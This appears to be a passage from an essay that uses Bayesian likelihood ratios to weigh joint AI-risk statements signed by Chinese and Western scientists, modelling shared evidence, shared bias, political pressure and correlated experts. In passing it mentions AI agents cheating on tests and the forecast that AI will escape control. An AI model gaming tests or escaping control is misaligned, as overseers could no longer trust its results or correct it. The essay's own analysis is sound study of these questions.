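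Without bias, the ratio would have been 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and an endorsement would have raised the reader's 20 per cent to 50 per cent. Bias also makes a refusal much more informative than an endorsement. The community refuses 10 per cent of the time if the risk is serious and 40 per cent of the time if it isn't, so a refusal has a ratio of 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25 and lowers the reader's 20 per cent to 6 per cent.

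### A second community

The value of a second endorsement depends on how much of their evidence and bias the two communities share. If they share neither, we can multiply their probabilities of endorsing. Both endorse with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 if the risk is serious and 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 if it isn't. The ratio is 2.25, which raises the reader's probability that the risk is serious from 20 to 36 per cent.

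Now suppose they have separate evidence but one shared bias, perhaps because the same organisers chose the people in both countries. Half the time, the bias makes both endorse. The rest of the time, each needs its own evidence of danger:

P(both endorse | serious) = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.82

P(both endorse | not serious) = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52

The ratio is about 1.58, and the reader ends at 28 per cent, hardly higher than after one endorsement.

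If instead the communities have read the same papers but have separate biases, both endorse whenever the papers point to danger. When the papers don't, both endorse only if both are biased, which happens 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 per cent of the time:

P(both endorse | serious) = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.85

P(both endorse | not serious) = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.40

The ratio is about 2.13, which brings the reader's probability to 35 per cent. Finally, if the two communities share both evidence and bias, the second always does what the first does, so its agreement adds no evidence.

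Dividing each ratio by the first community's 1.5 gives the second community's own contribution, which is the right-hand bracket in Goldman's formula.

| What the communities share | Ratio for both | Ratio the second adds | 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.25 | 1.50 | 36% |
| Evidence | 2.13 | 1.42 | 35% |
| Bias | 1.58 | 1.05 | 28% |
| Evidence and bias | 1.50 | 1.00 | 27% |

Here, a shared bias weakens the second endorsement as evidence far more than shared evidence does. If the risk isn't serious, one community still endorses the statement 60 per cent of the time, and bias alone would produce 50 of those 60 percentage points. Bias is therefore the main alternative explanation for the first endorsement. An endorsement from a second community with different biases helps to rule out that explanation, even if both communities have read all the same papers.

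The example is a simple case of a model that Claveau and Grenier used in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* to test whether varied evidence is always better. They found that it isn't. Suppose evidence of danger turns up only 30 per cent of the time if the risk is serious and 5 per cent if it isn't. If the two communities have separate biases, their joint endorsement has a ratio of 1.65 when they share their evidence and 1.53 when their evidence is separate. Two separate discoveries of such rare evidence would be unlikely even if the risk were serious, so the reader should suspect that at least one community endorsed through bias.

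### The ceiling set by shared evidence

The differences grow with the number of communities. The table shows the final probability for a reader who starts at 20 per cent, if every community asked endorses the warning.

| Communities | Nothing shared | Shared evidence, separate biases | Separate evidence, shared bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| 2 | 36% | 35% | 28% |
| 3 | 46% | 41% | 27% |
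| 5 | 65% | 47% | 25% |
| 10 | 94% | just under 50% | 22% |

With shared evidence, the ratio for n communities is (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5<sup>n</sup>) / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5<sup>n</sup>). As n grows, the probability that every community was biased, 0.5<sup>n</sup>, shrinks towards zero. The ratio approaches 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 but can't pass it, so the reader's probability can't rise above 50 per cent. The limit comes from the papers' error rate, as it did for the doctors who all relied on one pregnancy test.

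Dietrich and List (2004) proved a similar result for courts in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. If the evidence isn't strong enough, even an unlimited number of jurors can't establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt. A reader who starts at 20 per cent needs a likelihood ratio of 36 to reach 90 per cent. If the shared evidence has a ratio of 4, no number of endorsements can bring the reader to 90 per cent.

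Some of the evidence on AI is deliberately shared. Stephen Clare, a lead writer of the International AI Safety Report, told China Daily that the report was originally meant to build "a shared evidence base" for decisions about AI.

In the shared-bias column, each endorsement after the second makes the warning less credible. Even if the risk were serious, ten communities that honestly followed separate evidence would all find signs of danger only 11 per cent of the time. A single bias could easily produce all ten endorsements, so perfect agreement is mostly a sign of bias. One or two refusals would make the other endorsements more believable.

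### Pressure against signing

Local pressure can also discourage endorsement. Suppose one community has no bias towards signing, but its government silences it half the time whatever the evidence. It endorses only when its evidence points to danger and nobody stops it:

P(endorses | serious) = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

P(endorses | not serious) = 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1

The likelihood ratio is 4, so this single endorsement raises the reader's probability from 20 to 50 per cent, more than two endorsements from communities biased towards signing would. But an endorsement from a community under no pressure would have the same ratio.

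Pressure of this kind makes silence hard to interpret. Silence from a free and unbiased community has a ratio of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, which is strong evidence against the risk. If the community is silenced half the time, the ratio is 0.6 / 0.9, or about 0.67.

We can also combine a community rewarded for signing with one discouraged from it, roughly as with the Chinese and American signatories in Shanghai in 2025. If the two communities have separate evidence, their ratios multiply to 1.5 × 4 = 6, and the reader reaches 60 per cent. If they share the same evidence, the ratio stays at 4, because the discouraged community's endorsement already shows that this evidence points to danger, and the rewarded community's endorsement adds nothing. The example exaggerates the pressure on the Americans, which was mild.

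### Finding ten willing signatories

The example assumes that each community decides as a whole, but organisers need only a few people from each. Suppose a country has 1,000 AI researchers, of whom 30 per cent would be convinced of the danger if the risk were serious and 3 per cent if it weren't. The organisers want ten signatures and know whom to ask.

If the risk is serious, about 300 researchers are willing to sign, and the organisers will certainly find ten. If it isn't, about 30 are willing, and the chance that there are fewer than ten is about 1 in 180,000. The list of ten names therefore has a likelihood ratio of almost exactly 1. The number of willing researchers differs tenfold between the two cases, but a reader who sees only the list can't tell which case is true.

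The strength of the evidence depends mostly on how the organisers chose the names. If they had drawn ten researchers at random, and the researchers' opinions were independent, all ten signing would be 0.3<sup>10</sup> / 0.03<sup>10</sup>, or ten billion, times as likely with 30 per cent support as with 3 per cent.

Organisers have fewer people to choose from when they need someone famous. Suppose they want one signature from the country's ten most eminent researchers, and those ten are as likely to be convinced as anyone else. They will get it 97 per cent of the time if 30 per cent of the profession supports the statement, and 26 per cent of the time if 3 per cent does, a ratio of 3.7. One signature from a scientist of Yao's standing can therefore be better evidence than ten from a large profession, although the ratio would fall if Yao had other reasons to sign.

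### Why thirty signatures don't multiply

Multiplying the signatories' likelihood ratios is correct only if they all have separate evidence and separate biases. For thirty signatories with a ratio of 1.5 each, multiplying gives 1.5<sup>30</sup>, or about 190,000, which would raise a probability of 20 per cent to 99.998 per cent.

We can correct for dependence with the correlation between people's errors, written ρ (rho), which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if everyone makes the same error. Suppose each person's opinion is the truth plus an error with a variance of 1. If the errors are independent, the average of n opinions has a variance of 1/n. If every pair has correlation ρ, the variance is (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n. Setting this equal to 1/m and solving for m gives the number of independent opinions that would be just as accurate:

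m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For thirty signatories with a correlation of 0.5, m = 30 / 15.5, or about 1.9, so they count as about two independent people. Adding more signatories can't raise m above 1/ρ, which is 2 here.

*A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (Kahn, 2012) derived the same expression for experts who state probabilities. There it multiplies the logarithm of one expert's ratio, so thirty signatures with a ratio of 1.5 each have a combined ratio of 1.5<sup>1.94</sup>, or about 2.2, which brings the reader to 35 per cent. Kahn also found that treating simulated experts as independent worked well when they were, but that the forecasts rapidly worsened as the correlation and the number of experts rose. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) had already found the upper bounds for groups of dependent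 experts "remarkably low".

Nobody has measured the correlation among IDAIS signatories, but Kallen and Cooke (2002), in *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, measured it in other fields. They checked whether experts tended to guess too high or too low together on questions with known answers. Eight experts in a joint European and American nuclear safety study had an average correlation of about 0.55, while five Dutch property investment managers had 0.32. By the formula, the eight count as only 1.6 independent experts, fewer than the five, who count as 2.2. Kallen and Cooke could reject independence in only about half of their panels, but these were mostly panels that had answered more questions, so the shorter tests may have missed some dependence.

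*Bridging Dependence* (2026) models each person as either following an opinion leader, with probability π, or deciding alone. If the leader is as competent as everyone else, the correlation is π², so a correlation of 0.5 would require each person to follow the leader about 71 per cent of the time. Shared reading and friendships could produce the same correlation without a leader.

The formula also shows how much it matters that signatories come from two countries. Suppose fifteen are Western and fifteen are Chinese, with a correlation of 0.5 between signatories from the same country and c between those from different countries. The formula then becomes 30 / (1 + 14 × 0.5 + 15c).

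| Correlation between the two countries | Thirty signatories count as | Added by the second fifteen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.75 | 1.88 |
| 0.25 | 2.55 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 1.94 | 0.06 |

The second group's signatures double the evidence if the two groups have nothing in common, but add almost nothing if the groups are as closely connected as compatriots are. Chinese and Western signatories share books, organisers and meetings, so the middle row or something below it is more plausible than the first row, which is roughly what people commonly assume about Chinese signatures.

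These figures are rough because the formula is for opinions that vary by degree, while people either sign or don't. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates yes-or-no verdicts from fourteen advisers, each right 70 per cent of the time. If the advisers are independent, all fourteen are wrong together about once in 20 million questions. With a correlation of 0.5 between the hidden variables that determine their answers, this happens about once in 66 questions. At that correlation, all fourteen are right about 20 per cent of the time, so a unanimous verdict has a ratio of about 13. The formula would have given about 5, which is much closer to 13 than the 140,000 from simple multiplication.

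### Which inputs matter most for an IDAIS statement

For a real statement, evidence and bias are each partly shared. Suppose, as a central guess, that the Chinese and Western communities share their evidence 75 per cent of the time and their bias 50 per cent of the time. The four cases for two communities then have weights of 37.5 per cent (both shared), 37.5 per cent (evidence only), 12.5 per cent (bias only) and 12.5 per cent (neither). The chance that both endorse is a weighted average:

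P(both endorse | serious) = 0.375 × 0.9 + 0.375 × 0.85 + 0.125 × 0.82 + 0.125 × 0.81 = 0.86

P(both endorse | not serious) = 0.375 × 0.6 + 0.375 × 0.4 + 0.125 × 0.52 + 0.125 × 0.36 = 0.485

The likelihood ratio is 1.77, which raises a probability of 20 per cent to 31 per cent. The Western endorsement alone would have raised it to 27 per cent, so the Chinese one adds four percentage points.

The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their central values. The less favourable value comes first.

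| Input | Central value | Range | Ratio | 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a community endorses whatever the evidence | 50% | 90% to 20% | 1.10 to 2.98 | 22% to 43% |
| Chance that evidence points to danger when the risk isn't serious | 20% | 60% to 5% | 1.18 to 2.14 | 23% to 35% |
| How often the communities share a bias | 50% | 75% to 25% | 1.63 to 1.94 | 29% to 33% |
| How often they share evidence | 75% | 100% to 50% | 1.75 to 1.80 | 30% to 31% |

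The ranges are judgements based on what is known about the signatories. The chance of endorsing regardless could be 90 per cent, because the organisers could have filled the Chinese lists from a small minority. It could be much lower for the early statements, made when Beijing had no settled position to repeat, if the organisers had trouble finding eminent people who agreed. The evidence might point to danger 60 per cent of the time even without a serious risk, since we would also expect ordinary faulty software to produce agents that cheat on tests. For that rate to be as low as 5 per cent, the evidence would have to be of a kind that seldom raises false alarms, and nobody yet has such evidence for the forecast that AI will escape control.

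The Chinese and Western communities may share a bias through the organisers and the wish for research funding, but less so through politics. Bostrom's influence suggests that they also share much of their evidence, though Zhang Bo's reasoning suggests that they don't share all of it.

The result depends most on each community's chance of endorsing the statement regardless. It depends least on whether the communities share evidence, but only because the central guess sets that chance so high. When the chance is 50 per cent, moving from fully shared to fully separate evidence raises the result only from 30 to 32 per cent. When it is 20 per cent, the same move raises the result from 41 to 49 per cent.

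With every input at its least favourable value, the ratio is 1.03 and the reader's estimate stays at about 20 per cent. With every input at its most favourable value, the ratio is 6.9 and the estimate rises to 63 per cent. Both combinations are unlikely. A ratio between 1 and 3 is reasonable for one IDAIS statement, and the ratio is lower for repeat signatures.

The reader's starting probability affects the result more than any of these inputs. With the central ratio of 1.77, someone who starts at 5 per cent ends at 9 per cent, and someone who starts at 50 per cent ends at 64 per cent, so two people can agree on how strong the signatures are as evidence and still disagree about the danger.

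A record of whom the IDAIS organisers invited and who declined would be the most useful new information. If many eminent scientists in both countries had refused, that would count against the warning, but it would also show that signing was not automatic.
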